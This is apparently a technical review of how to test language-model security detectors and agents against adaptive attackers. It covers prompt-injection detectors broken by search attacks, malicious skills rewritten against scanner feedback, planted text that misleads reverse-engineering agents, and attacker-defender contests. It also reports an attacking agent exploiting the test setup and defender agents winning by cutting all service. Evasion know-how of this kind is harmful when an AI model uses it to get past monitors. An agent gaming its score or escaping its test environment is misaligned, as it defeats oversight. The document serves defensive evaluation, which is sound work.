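Checking which records an agent read can't show whether it detects attacks that mimic normal activity, because the agent may read every relevant record and still miss the attack. The test has to measure whether the agent can tell an intruder from someone doing a normal job, so the harmless cases matter as much as the attacks.

If the harmless activity is too simple, almost any intrusion will stand out. If it contains no system administration, an agent can score well by flagging all administration, which would make it useless at a real company. Each disguised attack therefore needs a harmless counterpart that uses the same tools on similar machines. For example, an intruder's remote script could be paired with an administrator's script that installs an update. The agent should also have the information a human analyst would have, such as work schedules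 and approved change requests. Without it, the two may be impossible to tell apart, as in the study by Tsegai and colleagues, where the log lines of some attack alerts matched harmless ones.

Real company logs are private and may contain undiscovered intrusions. *Chimera* (2025) simulates a company instead, with language-model agents playing employees and producing six kinds of activity record. Some agents play malicious insiders, including ones whose actions look like normal administration apart from subtle anomalies. The main risk is that simulated employees behave more regularly than real ones, so a tester should compare their activity with some real records before trusting the false-positive rate.

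### Checking that the altered attack still works

Disguising an attack can stop it from working. A detector that lets a broken attack through hasn't missed anything, but a test that doesn't check whether the attack still works would count this as a successful evasion. Suppose an agent detects 100 attacks in their original form but lets 90 of them through once they are disguised. If 30 of those 90 no longer do any harm, the evasion rate is 60%, not 90%.

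Earlier tests of malicious skills assumed that the agent had already chosen the skill. Najjar and colleagues instead had a router choose from a pool that also held 2,000 harmless skills. The router ranked the malicious skills first in only about 11% of tasks, and adding this step cut the success of existing attacks by 87% to 97%. When they tuned their attack to blend in better with the rest of the skill, the router ranked it first more often, but the attack succeeded less often overall. A more natural disguise can therefore be worse for the attacker, and a test that measures only whether the disguise works would wrongly rate the better-disguised attack as stronger.

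Ji and colleagues checked their disguised skills less thoroughly. They confirmed that the parts needed for the attack were still present. They also disguised harmless skills, ran them on 87 ordinary tasks with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no detectable loss of performance. This shows that the disguise doesn't generally break a skill, but not that each of the 1,613 malicious ones still did harm. Results from their sandbox are better evidence, though for a different set of skills. It flagged 84% of rewritten and 91% of packed real malicious skills for what they did, and none of the harmless packed ones, so most of the disguised attacks probably still worked.

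The most direct check is to run every altered attack on an isolated copy of the target and look for the result the attacker wanted, such as a test password arriving at a server the tester controls. MalSkillBench, the source of the 622 real skills, similarly includes computer-generated attacks only if they show the expected behaviour when run, according to Truong-Le and colleagues. For an intrusion that lasts weeks, the tester has to check the final goal as well as the separate steps, because a stolen password may expire before the disguise allows the intruder to use it.

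## Testing against attackers who adapt to the detector

In many of the evasion tests described so far, the attacker couldn't learn from failure. Choi and colleagues, for example, tried one cover story per file and didn't rewrite it when it failed. Real attackers can change what didn't work and try again, so a test of robustness needs an attacker who does the same.

### Robustness as a worst case

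A tester starts with a set of attacks that do real harm. A strategy is any method of altering them, including the way the attacker revises an attack after a failed attempt. For each attack, the strategy ends with one version that still works. If the alterations break the attack, the attacker goes back to the original. Let d(s) be the share of these final versions that the detector flags when the attacker uses strategy s. The detector's robustness is the lowest value that any available strategy can reach:

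R(K, B) = min d(s), over all strategies s that fit knowledge K and budget B

K stands for what the attacker knows in advance and learns along the way, and B for the number of attempts.

Going back to the original prevents a strategy that breaks most attacks from looking effective. If a strategy broke 99 of 100 attacks and got the remaining one past the detector, the detection rate among the attacks that still work would be zero, although the attacker would have achieved almost nothing.

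No tester can try every attack strategy, so testing gives only an upper bound on robustness. If a tester tries three strategies and gets detection rates of 97%, 80% and 62%, robustness is at most 62%, because a fourth strategy could lower the minimum, perhaps to 10%, but couldn't raise it. If the fourth strategy doesn't lower the minimum, the tester can't tell from that result alone whether the detector is strong or the attacker was weak.

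Attackers can also combine strategies. If two strategies each hide a different 40 of 100 attacks, an attacker who can use both hides 80. The tester should therefore count an attack as having evaded detection if any strategy hid it.

A lower bound has to come from the design of the system. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a large cloud provider and put Google's Gemini 4 at the end of a triage pipeline. Ordinary software sent every alert above a certain risk score straight to analysts, so the model could not close it. About 80% of the attacks that the pipeline detected reached analysts regardless of the model's output. An attacker can't get those alerts closed by deceiving the model, however many times they try, but could still act more quietly to keep the risk score below the threshold.

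Canale also tested the full pipeline with an adaptive attacker who saw only the verdicts and had four or eight attempts, depending on the experiment. The attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted, but with so few cases, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 35%. Under similar limits, adaptive cover stories did evade a model tested outside the full pipeline.

### The attack loop

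An adaptive test repeats five steps for each attack:

1. A person or a program proposes an altered version.
2. The tester checks on an isolated machine that this version still does its harm.
3. The detector examines it.
4. The attacker receives whatever feedback the test allows.
5. The attacker revises the version, and the loop starts again until a version gets through or the budget runs out.

Without step 2, testers may count broken attacks as evasions, or credit the detector for attacks that failed for other reasons. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a detector that gives an AI agent fake tools as traps. If the agent uses one, an attacker has probably taken it over. The paper reports that 1,728 adaptive attempts produced no evasions on commercial models, but that total covers all four models tested, and there is nothing to detect until an attack succeeds. GPT-5-mini refused every attack, so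 its runs don't test the traps. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 attacks succeeded and the traps caught all of them. That is good evidence, but with only 43 cases, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 7%. These cases also came from 48 prepared attacks that the researchers ran several times in three languages, without revising them between runs.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the share of attacks that both achieve their aim and escape detection in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They gave the attacker full access to a model and to HiddenDetect, a detector that monitors the model's internal signals. They first set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless prompts, which prevents a detector from appearing robust by flagging everything. On Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, 81% of the attacks made the model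 misbehave, and 78% of the attacks both made it misbehave and escaped detection.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the 78% by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector missed. This is accurate only if the detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often, so counting the attacks that both succeed and go undetected is safer.

Automated attackers also need a score that measures how close each attempt came to succeeding, and they exploit any mistakes in it. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not a meaningful attack. The researchers therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

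### What the attacker has to work with

The result of an adaptive test is hard to interpret unless the tester states the attacker's knowledge, feedback and budget, and whether the attacker had a copy of the detector.

An attacker's knowledge of the detector can range from a guess that some language model reads the logs to having the source code and thresholds. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a collection of prompt-injection detectors. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of the 20 once the attacker knew its scoring table and adapted to it. In another experiment, the whole collection caught all 20 attacks that had evaded a different detector in it. This shows that the other detectors can catch attacks that one misses, but the attacker had targeted only that one. An attacker who targeted the whole collection might do much better.

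An attacker may get no feedback, a sign that comes days later (a stolen password stops working), a verdict, a confidence score or a full explanation. Even a bare verdict helps the attacker. In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that screens what an AI agent reads. The attacker had five queries and learned only whether the defence had blocked or missed each attempt, but still got 38 of 63 cases through. The team then repaired the defence, and it caught all 38, though its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. However, those 38 attacks had been adapted to the old version, so they were only a static test of the repaired one.

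A budget is only clear if the tester defines what counts as an attempt. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents another defence for AI agents, allows 200 evaluations per case and defines one evaluation as a full run of the agent with one candidate text. The tester should also state what the attacker loses when an attempt fails, which might be a few seconds of computing time, an account or the only way into the network.

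Finally, an attacker with a copy of the detector can practise without anyone noticing the failed attempts. The copy may have the same model version, instructions, search tools and company records as the real agent, or only the same underlying model.

### Twenty attempts in private or one in public

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of evading the detector, and attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 20 attempts on a private copy of the detector evades it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the attacker has to use the real system and the first detection ends the campaign, the chance is 5%, because the first attempt has to succeed. If the defenders step in only after five detections, the chance is about 23%.

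The 64% helps the attacker only if an attack that beats the copy also beats the real detector, which depends on why the copy missed it. Language models can give different verdicts on the same file, as Choi found. If the 5% comes entirely from this variation, an attack that beat the copy still has only a 5% chance against the real detector. If the copy missed the attack because of something in the attack itself, an identical detector should miss it too. A tester can distinguish these cases by running each successful attack several more times on a fresh copy.

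Attackers can realistically practise in private against any detector they can install or buy. Anyone can run open-source skill scanners on their own machine, and the attacker in Ji and colleagues' study rescanned each skill after every change. An agent inside a company's SOC is harder to practise against because its verdicts also depend on the company's records and instructions. An attacker can probably get access to the same model, but their copy of the agent will only be approximate.

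Limiting the attacker to a single attempt fits an intruder who depends on one stolen account. If the agent flags the first suspicious login and the team locks the account, the campaign may well be over. But if the alert waits in a queue for hours, the intruder can keep trying. Outsiders usually lose less when they are caught, so they get many attempts at the real system. Someone who probes web servers can switch to another address after a block, and someone who publishes malicious packages can open a new account.

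### The same mistake in image recognition

Researchers learned to distrust fixed tests from work on image classifiers, before anyone built defences for language models. More than a decade ago, they found that slight changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Others proposed defences and reported good results against known attacks, but new attacks broke those defences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images.

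*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) advised developers to state what the attacker knows and to test their own defences with attacks designed to defeat those defences. Many developers did this, but often badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively.

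*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that language-model defences are now tested less well than defences in image research were a decade ago. Developers reuse old attack prompts or run a standard attack program with a small budget. Such programs were far better than people at finding attacks on images, but skilled people still beat them on text. Withstanding an off-the-shelf tool is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, as is StreamSpot's survival of a week-long attack by Goyal and colleagues.

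### Twelve defences and what happened to the detectors

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They included warnings in the model's instructions, extra training, separate detectors, and hidden checks that rely on a secret. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

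The researchers used four methods of attack:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal values to calculate which changes to a text bring it closer to the attacker's goal.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores that its attempts receive. The model had five rounds per session and 32 sessions per case.
- Search keeps a varied pool of promising attempts and has a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite them. The limit was 800 queries per case.
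- Human red-teaming was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Four of the twelve defences were detectors that screen text for prompt injection. The table compares a fixed attack with the search, for agents running on two models. Success rates are shares of 80 test cases, except that some cases were left out for the Protect AI detector because the detector made them impossible. To succeed, an attack had to get past the detector and make the agent carry out the attacker's task. The median number of queries covers only cases in which the search succeeded.

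| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |

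The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so that test couldn't show any difference between the detectors. The search succeeded in 49% of cases with the best detector and 81% with the worst.

PIGuard held up best, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a detector. Some of the detector's resistance may therefore come from blocking too much, and the researchers doubt that it would hold up at an acceptable false-positive rate.

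These success rates shouldn't be applied directly to security agents. At least three of the four detectors are small classifiers that screen text before an agent acts on it, while a security agent can look for more evidence. The attack search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an intruder would almost never see. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the study shows that a success rate of zero for a fixed attack is very weak evidence that an adaptive attack will fail, and this should apply to any detector built on a language model.

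The human attackers did even better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Much of this advantage came from pooling the results of several people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios alone, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

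The competition also shows that a success rate depends heavily on what the tester counts. With a defence called MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3% of submissions succeeded. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of producing at least one success.

### Skills revised against scanner feedback

The closest equivalent of this experiment for security scanners is in *SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026), which used a language model to add harmful behaviour to 17 official Anthropic skills. The model spread the behaviour across the instructions and scripts, so a scanner has to consider both together to recognise it.

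Three scanners then checked each altered skill: the rule-based skill-security-scan, the commercial Snyk Agent Scan and a language model. If any of them detected the attack, the attacking model received the new findings and wrote another version, up to five in total. Kim and colleagues ran the process with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 as attackers and ended up with 187 altered skills.

The first revision lowered the language-model scanner's detection rate from 41.3% to 27.1% on GPT-4o-mini's attacks, from 84.1% to 73.0% on GPT-5.4-mini's and from 92.1% to 85.5% on GPT-5.4's. Judging from these figures, each attacking model seems to have faced a scanner that ran on that same model, so the rates can't be used to rank the attackers.

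Later revisions helped the attacker less. Detection stayed below its starting level in every round but sometimes rose again. The detection rate for GPT-4o-mini's attacks, for example, ended at 35.4%. Kim and colleagues think the accumulated feedback made the attacker's instructions too long and unfocused. Their final results use the latest valid version of each skill. A sensible attacker would keep the best version, so the final detection rates are probably too high.

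The attacking models also refused some of the work. In the last round, GPT-5.4-mini failed to produce a stealthier version in 42.9% of cases, mostly by returning the old one unchanged. GPT-5.4 failed in 9.2%. A criminal could use a model without such safety training, so the test may overstate the scanner's strength.

The table shows the detection rates on the final versions, with a row for each attacking model and a column for each scanner.

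| Attacking model | skill-security-scan | Snyk Agent Scan | GPT-4o-mini as scanner | GPT-5.4-mini as scanner | GPT-5.4 as scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (48 skills) | 2.1% | 16.7% | 35.4% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (63 skills) | 6.4% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 71.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (76 skills) | 7.9% | 9.2% | 23.7% | 79.0% | 86.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that only a scanner about as capable as the attacking model can detect its attacks reliably. The evidence that scanner strength matters is convincing, because the detection rate on GPT-5.4's attacks rises from 23.7% to 86.8% as the scanning model improves. The effect of attacker strength is much less clear. Both smaller scanning models found GPT-5.4-mini's attacks harder to detect than GPT-5.4's, and the differences for the GPT-5.4 scanner were small enough to be due to chance.

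The attacker also knew the published rules of skill-security-scan, which helps explain that scanner's very low detection rates. Kim and colleagues call these rates a lower bound, meaning that ordinary attackers would evade detection less often. But a better attacker could push the rates lower still, so they are upper bounds on robustness. However, the study didn't run the altered skills to confirm that they do harm, so some of the missed attacks may not work.

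Kim and colleagues also trained their own scanner, based on the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. It detected 67 of the 76 skills that GPT-5.4 had altered (88.2%), one more than GPT-5.4 itself detected. But this is a static result, because the attacker had revised those skills to evade other scanners, and Kim and colleagues report no adaptive attack on this one. The scanner was also trained on 1,219 attacks that GPT-5.4 had made from other skills with the same method, so the test attacks resembled its training data. A fair comparison with GPT-5.4 would require putting the scanner in the loop and letting the attacker start again.

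### A search on one model that misled another

An attacker may not need a copy of the same model. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that works out what a program does without its source code. The agent is a language model connected to Ghidra, a tool that turns a compiled program back into readable code.

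The attack used a genetic algorithm to find planted text that would make the agent describe a completely different program. The algorithm tested a batch of texts, kept the best, combined and changed them, and tested the new batch. It scored each text by how likely the model was to give the wrong description. This requires the model's word probabilities, which an attacker can easily get from a model running on their own computer.

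Crawford and colleagues ran the search on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, using two simple, harmless programs. They then reused the resulting text in two slightly larger programs. Qwen3-8B described the wrong program in all four cases, and so did GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was not used in the search. The larger model also ran an extra tool that listed text from the real program, but in one case it dismissed that text as old code the programmer had reused.

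This is a warning for anyone who keeps the exact model behind a detector secret, but the evidence is thin. Crawford and colleagues tested four tiny programs and no commercial models, and they report neither success rates over repeated runs nor the number of queries. An agent that misdescribes a harmless program also might not call malware benign, because malware might contain other warning signs that the planted text doesn't explain.

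### Realistic attackers and budget curves

Developers can reasonably object that few of their customers will face attackers like these. An intruder in a company network doesn't have hundreds of people competing to help and doesn't see a confidence score after each attempt. A detector that fails after 800 queries with feedback might still work for years against attackers who get only three attempts without feedback.

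*The Attacker Moves Second* deliberately assumes a powerful attacker because it tests whether a defence can be broken, not how much work that takes. Security researchers also traditionally assume that the attacker knows how a system is designed. Against the four detectors protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks took a median of between 21 and 46 queries, which anyone with a copy of the detector could easily run.

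Testers can report results for several attackers instead of settling this argument. For each level of attacker knowledge and feedback, they can plot the detection rate after 1, 5, 20, 100 and more attempts, which shows differences between detectors that a single rate would hide. Suppose one detector catches 95% of attacks after one attempt but 20% after 100, while another catches 85% after one and 75% after 100. The first is better for a company whose attackers get one attempt, but the second is much better for a public package scanner that anyone can download.

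Testing only small attack budgets can make a detector look much more robust than it is. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) reports attacks on a conventional malware classifier. In one setting, the attack succeeded in 19.91% of cases with 10 optimisation steps and 92.99% with 50. A tester who stopped at 10 would have reported that about four out of five attacks fail. In another setting, with a different penalty for straying from the original data, the same increase in steps raised the success rate only from 2.84% to 3.51%. A success rate that barely rises with more steps may therefore reflect restrictions on the attacker, which the tester has to justify.

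Giving an attacker more attempts or more information can't make a detector more robust, because the attacker can ignore them. If the measured detection rate rises, as it sometimes did in Kim and colleagues' later rounds, the search has become worse at finding attacks. Testers can avoid this error by keeping the best working version of the attack found so far for each case.

They should also repeat the search from different starting points, since *The Attacker Moves Second* found large differences between runs. A curve that levels off doesn't prove that the search has reached the minimum. Against one of the twelve defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored poorly until about halfway through training, then found a few partial successes and quickly developed them into a working attack. The plotted curve should therefore stop at the largest budget tested.

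## Contests between attacking and defending agents

In the attack loop described above, the detector gives a verdict and then waits for the next attempt. After one suspicious login, a live defender can also search for related activity, lock the account, disconnect the machine or change passwords, which may block the intruder's later steps. The intruder can respond by slowing down or trying another route.

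With a live defender, the tester also no longer has to guess how much a failed attempt sets the intruder back, because that depends on how the defender responds.

The defender wins if it notices and contains the intruder before the intruder reaches the goal. Moving quietly makes an intruder harder to notice but also lengthens the attack, so it doesn't always help.

### The same networks with and without a defender

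Testers run these contests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. Most ranges have no defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without a defending agent. Six of the nine authors work at the security company Alias Robotics, and the other three at CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the networks.

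The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 in every defended run. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model for organisations that can't send their data to a cloud service. Alias2-mini appears to be Alias Robotics' own model, which would give the company an interest in how well it performs, although the paper declares no competing interests.

The team tried three placements of the defender on two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. Each machine held a "flag", a file that the attacker could read only after taking control of the machine. Each run lasted an hour.

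| Defender | Flags taken, small network (of 6) | Flags taken, large network (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent on a single important machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent in control of all machines | 0 | 0 |

Guarding a single machine did little because the attacker could go around it. The small network had a second web server with the same flaw, and the large one had ten equivalent web servers. The two defending models' results differed by only one flag across all these runs.

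In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defending agents cut attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% seems to come from a third network, where the attacker took 6 machines with a defender present and 11 without one. The summary leaves out the runs with a single guarded machine, where the attacker took 60% to 70% of the flags, and a run in which it took 11 of 13 machines.

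### Hardening or detection

On the small and large networks, the protection came almost entirely from hardening, which means making machines more difficult to break into. The defenders knew from their instructions that an attack was coming and that they should secure the machines. They finished the initial work in 3 to 15 minutes, while an unopposed attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to take its first flag, so a defender could win without noticing the attacker.

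On the large network, the winning defenders set the firewalls to refuse connections by default, which made every server unreachable. Their instructions included keeping services running, but only flags counted toward the score. A company that blocked connections to its own web servers this way would cause an outage. Contests therefore also need to score whether ordinary users can still do their work, just as detection tests need to measure the false-positive rate.

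The two networks from CYBER RANGES gave the defender more opportunity to respond to an intruder. The defender also had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords.

| Network | Defender | Length of run | Machines taken | First detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | None (better of two runs) | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 | No defender |
| One company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 | About 2 hours |
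| One company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 | About 20 minutes |
| Two organisations | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16, including some outside the planned 15 | No defender |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 | 32 minutes |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 | Never |

The best evidence for a live response comes from Opus 4.6 on the two-organisation network. It detected the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for another way in without finding one.

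Even there, the defender may not account for the whole result. On the same network, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine, monitored the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attacker, yet the attacker still took nothing. The strong passwords and limits on login attempts already in place were enough to keep it out. The comparison with 48 undefended hours is also unfair to the attacker, which took only three machines in its first undefended session of about four hours.

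### Early detection followed by defeat

On the company network, alias2-mini detected the intruder in about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 in about 2 hours, but alias2-mini still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as were lost with no defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe its detection as ten times faster, but by their figures it was about six times faster.

Part of that early detection may have been a false alarm. The defender blocked suspicious connections from one part of the network, and the paper lists the effect as blocking connections from the monitoring system's own agents.

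The attacker copied the password data for the whole network after 1 hour and 44 minutes, so the defender had well over an hour to act on its warning. It didn't change any of the network's passwords and left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. In the fourth hour, it locked itself out of its own machine by switching off password logins without setting up another way to log in. The team had developed the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 and hadn't adapted them for alias2-mini, which may explain some of these mistakes. A test that measured only time to detection would still have ranked alias2-mini first on this network.

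Opus 4.6 did change the passwords but left the monitoring system's factory passwords in place. The attacker logged in there, searched the records of the defender's commands and found a newly changed administrator password. The defender's response therefore gave the attacker information, whereas in a query test the attacker learns only what the tester decides to reveal.

It is unclear how much Opus 4.6 helped on this network. The attacker took 6 machines in the defended run and 11 in the better of its two undefended runs, but it also took only 6 in the other undefended run, because some workstations crashed. The defended run lasted almost three times as long as the better undefended one, but the attacker already had the network's password data after about four and a half hours. Each pairing of attacker and defender was run only once, so luck could explain much of the difference.

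### Noisy attackers and leaky ranges

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the attacker to be stealthy, but it scanned the network and guessed passwords, which set off thousands of alerts. They accept that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders detect intruders. They also told the attacker to lie low for two or three days if it strongly suspected it had been detected, but no defended run lasted longer than about 12 hours. A test of patient intruders needs much longer runs, or a way to compress time without changing what the defender sees.

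The attacker also exploited the test setup. In one run, attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords. When the attacker couldn't reach its intended targets, it sometimes attacked the system hosting the range. The team had to put the two agents on separate machines and declare the hosting system off limits, because otherwise a contest can end up measuring how well the attacker exploits the test.

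### A competition with many attackers and defenders

A contest between two agents shows little about how either would do against other opponents. *Adaptive Adversaries* and *ACEA* describe tournaments that allow many pairings. The tournament design can also be used for security agents, but the success rates don't apply to them because both tournaments test whether an AI system resists manipulation, not whether it detects intrusions.

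*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents Security Arena, which has 21 scenarios. The defender does an ordinary job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker writes part of what the defender reads. In one scenario, the attacker writes an author's reply to reviewers and tries to get a weak paper accepted. Software checks whether the defender's output breaks a fixed rule.

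For a competition in March and April 2026, participants submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, and the organisers added one of each. All used the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, so the differences between them came from the instructions and software around it. The 18,422 scored battles used 21 scenarios, which the organisers had kept separate from the ten development scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of battles against the best defender and 32.2% against the worst.

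The 5.7% figure is doubtful because it excludes battles in which the defender crashed or timed out. This defender has only 438 scored battles, about half as many as most other defenders. The competition originally counted these failures as wins for the attacker, which puts this defender's rate at about 53%, the worst in the competition.

The defender with the next-lowest attack success rate, 8.5%, fought a full set of battles and gave a helpful answer to 97.8% of harmless requests at the first attempt. Across the teams, attack success was almost uncorrelated with helpfulness, so the safer defenders don't seem to have won by refusing more requests. However, helpfulness was measured on the development scenarios, and possibly on other versions of the defenders.

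Jain and colleagues also used stronger models to test how much each side's memory matters. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers without that history won none of 36, even though they had just as many attempts.

Defenders normally started each round with no memory of earlier ones. When the team let them remember earlier rounds, attackers won 17 of 54 battles instead of 31. An agent that judges every alert separately is similar to the defenders without memory, because it can't recognise the tenth attempt as part of a series. A contest should therefore give the agent whatever memory it would have in a real SOC.

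### Who stopped the attack

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses an arena in which an attacker and a defender compete over a chatbot that holds invented secrets. When the defender blocks an attack, the arena still runs it on the chatbot and keeps the answer hidden. The tester can then see whether the attack would have worked, and so tell a defender that stopped strong attacks from one that faced only weak ones.

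The arena also records whether the defender or the chatbot stopped each attack. In one run of 30 rounds, a very simple defence got a perfect score without blocking anything, because the chatbot itself refused every request. With the weakest defence, attack success ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the model behind the chatbot.

These numbers come from only one attacker and mostly from single runs. Three runs of one pairing gave attack success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, so a tester who ran it once could have seen 0% and concluded that the defence was perfect.

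Comparing the cyber-range results with runs that had no defender would also change some of them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report a 33% defence rate for an agent guarding one database on the large network, because the attacker took 20 of 30 flags. The attacker also took 20 flags when there was no defender, so the agent prevented nothing.

### Reading a table of attackers and defenders

A tournament's results form a matrix, with a row for each attacker and a column for each defender. Suppose three attackers each make the same 100 intrusions against three security agents. The table shows how many intrusions reach their goal undetected.

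| Attacker | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Attacker 2 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Attacker 3 | 50 | 28 | 45 |
| Average | 20 | 26 | 25 |
| Worst opponent | 50 | 28 | 45 |

Agent A has the best average but the worst score against its strongest opponent, a measure on which agent B does best. The average is useful if the attackers in the table are about equally common in real life, which is rarely true of tournament entries. If someone enters a copy of attacker 3, agent A's average rises to 27.5 and agent B's to 26.5, so agent B now has the better (lower) average although neither agent has changed. Each agent's score against its strongest opponent stays the same.

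An intruder who can use all three methods may do better than any single attacker. Against agent B, such an intruder could complete as few as 28 intrusions, if the three attackers succeed with the same ones, or as many as 78, if they succeed with different ones. Against agent A, the number is between 50 and 60. Agent B might therefore be the weaker choice, but the matrix isn't enough to determine this, so the tester also needs a record of which intrusions each attacker completed.

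Worst-opponent scores are also sensitive to luck. Suppose 20 attackers each have a true success rate of 10% and fight 20 battles against the same defender. The chance that at least one wins 25% or more of its battles is about 59%. The tester should therefore rerun the top-scoring attacker's battles before reporting the result.

Jain and colleagues published a real matrix of this kind, with 105 battles in each cell. The numbers are attack success rates.

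| Attacker | Claude Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| Average | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Opus is the best defender, both on average and against its toughest opponent, but its lead over GPT-5.4 is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 does better under a broader scoring rule, which counts an attack as successful if protected information appears anywhere in the output. Under that rule, attackers succeed 48 times in 315 against Opus and 34 times against GPT-5.4.

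Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal a protected password in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in only 3. When they forged reviewers' scores, they fooled Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and never fooled Opus.

Combining the three attackers helped most against Gemini. The Opus attacker alone succeeded at least once in 7 of the 21 scenarios against Opus, 8 against GPT-5.4 and 9 against Gemini. Adding the other two attackers raised the count to 9 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini, but left it at 7 for Opus. A tester who used only the Opus attacker would have missed 3 of the 12 scenarios in which Gemini was vulnerable.

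### When opponents learn only each other's habits

If both agents adapt during a tournament, they can overfit by learning tactics that work only against each other. The defender might learn to recognise one attacker's favourite tools, while the attacker learns to exploit one defender's blind spot. Both would score better without getting better at security in general. They can also end up repeating earlier strategies if the defender's fix for a new attack makes an old one work again.

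Winning attacks are often specific to the defender they beat. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful series of attacks and replayed each three times against all three models. The attacks worked again on the original model in 67% of trials but on the other two in only 12%. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 72% of trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 5%.

A defence can also be specific to one kind of attack. The same team added a paragraph telling defenders to distrust later additions that contradict earlier text, the method used in the forged reviews. Successful forgeries fell from 13 of 45 to none, but attackers still obtained the password in 18 of 45 battles, the same number as before.

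Testers can check for overfitting by freezing the defender and testing it against attackers it has never faced and older versions of attackers it has already beaten. They should also use new networks, since a defender can memorise a network as easily as it can memorise an opponent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used the same attacking model throughout, so their results can't show how the defenders would perform against an unfamiliar one.

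### Attackers in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked how quickly attacking agents are improving. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By May, according to AISI, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

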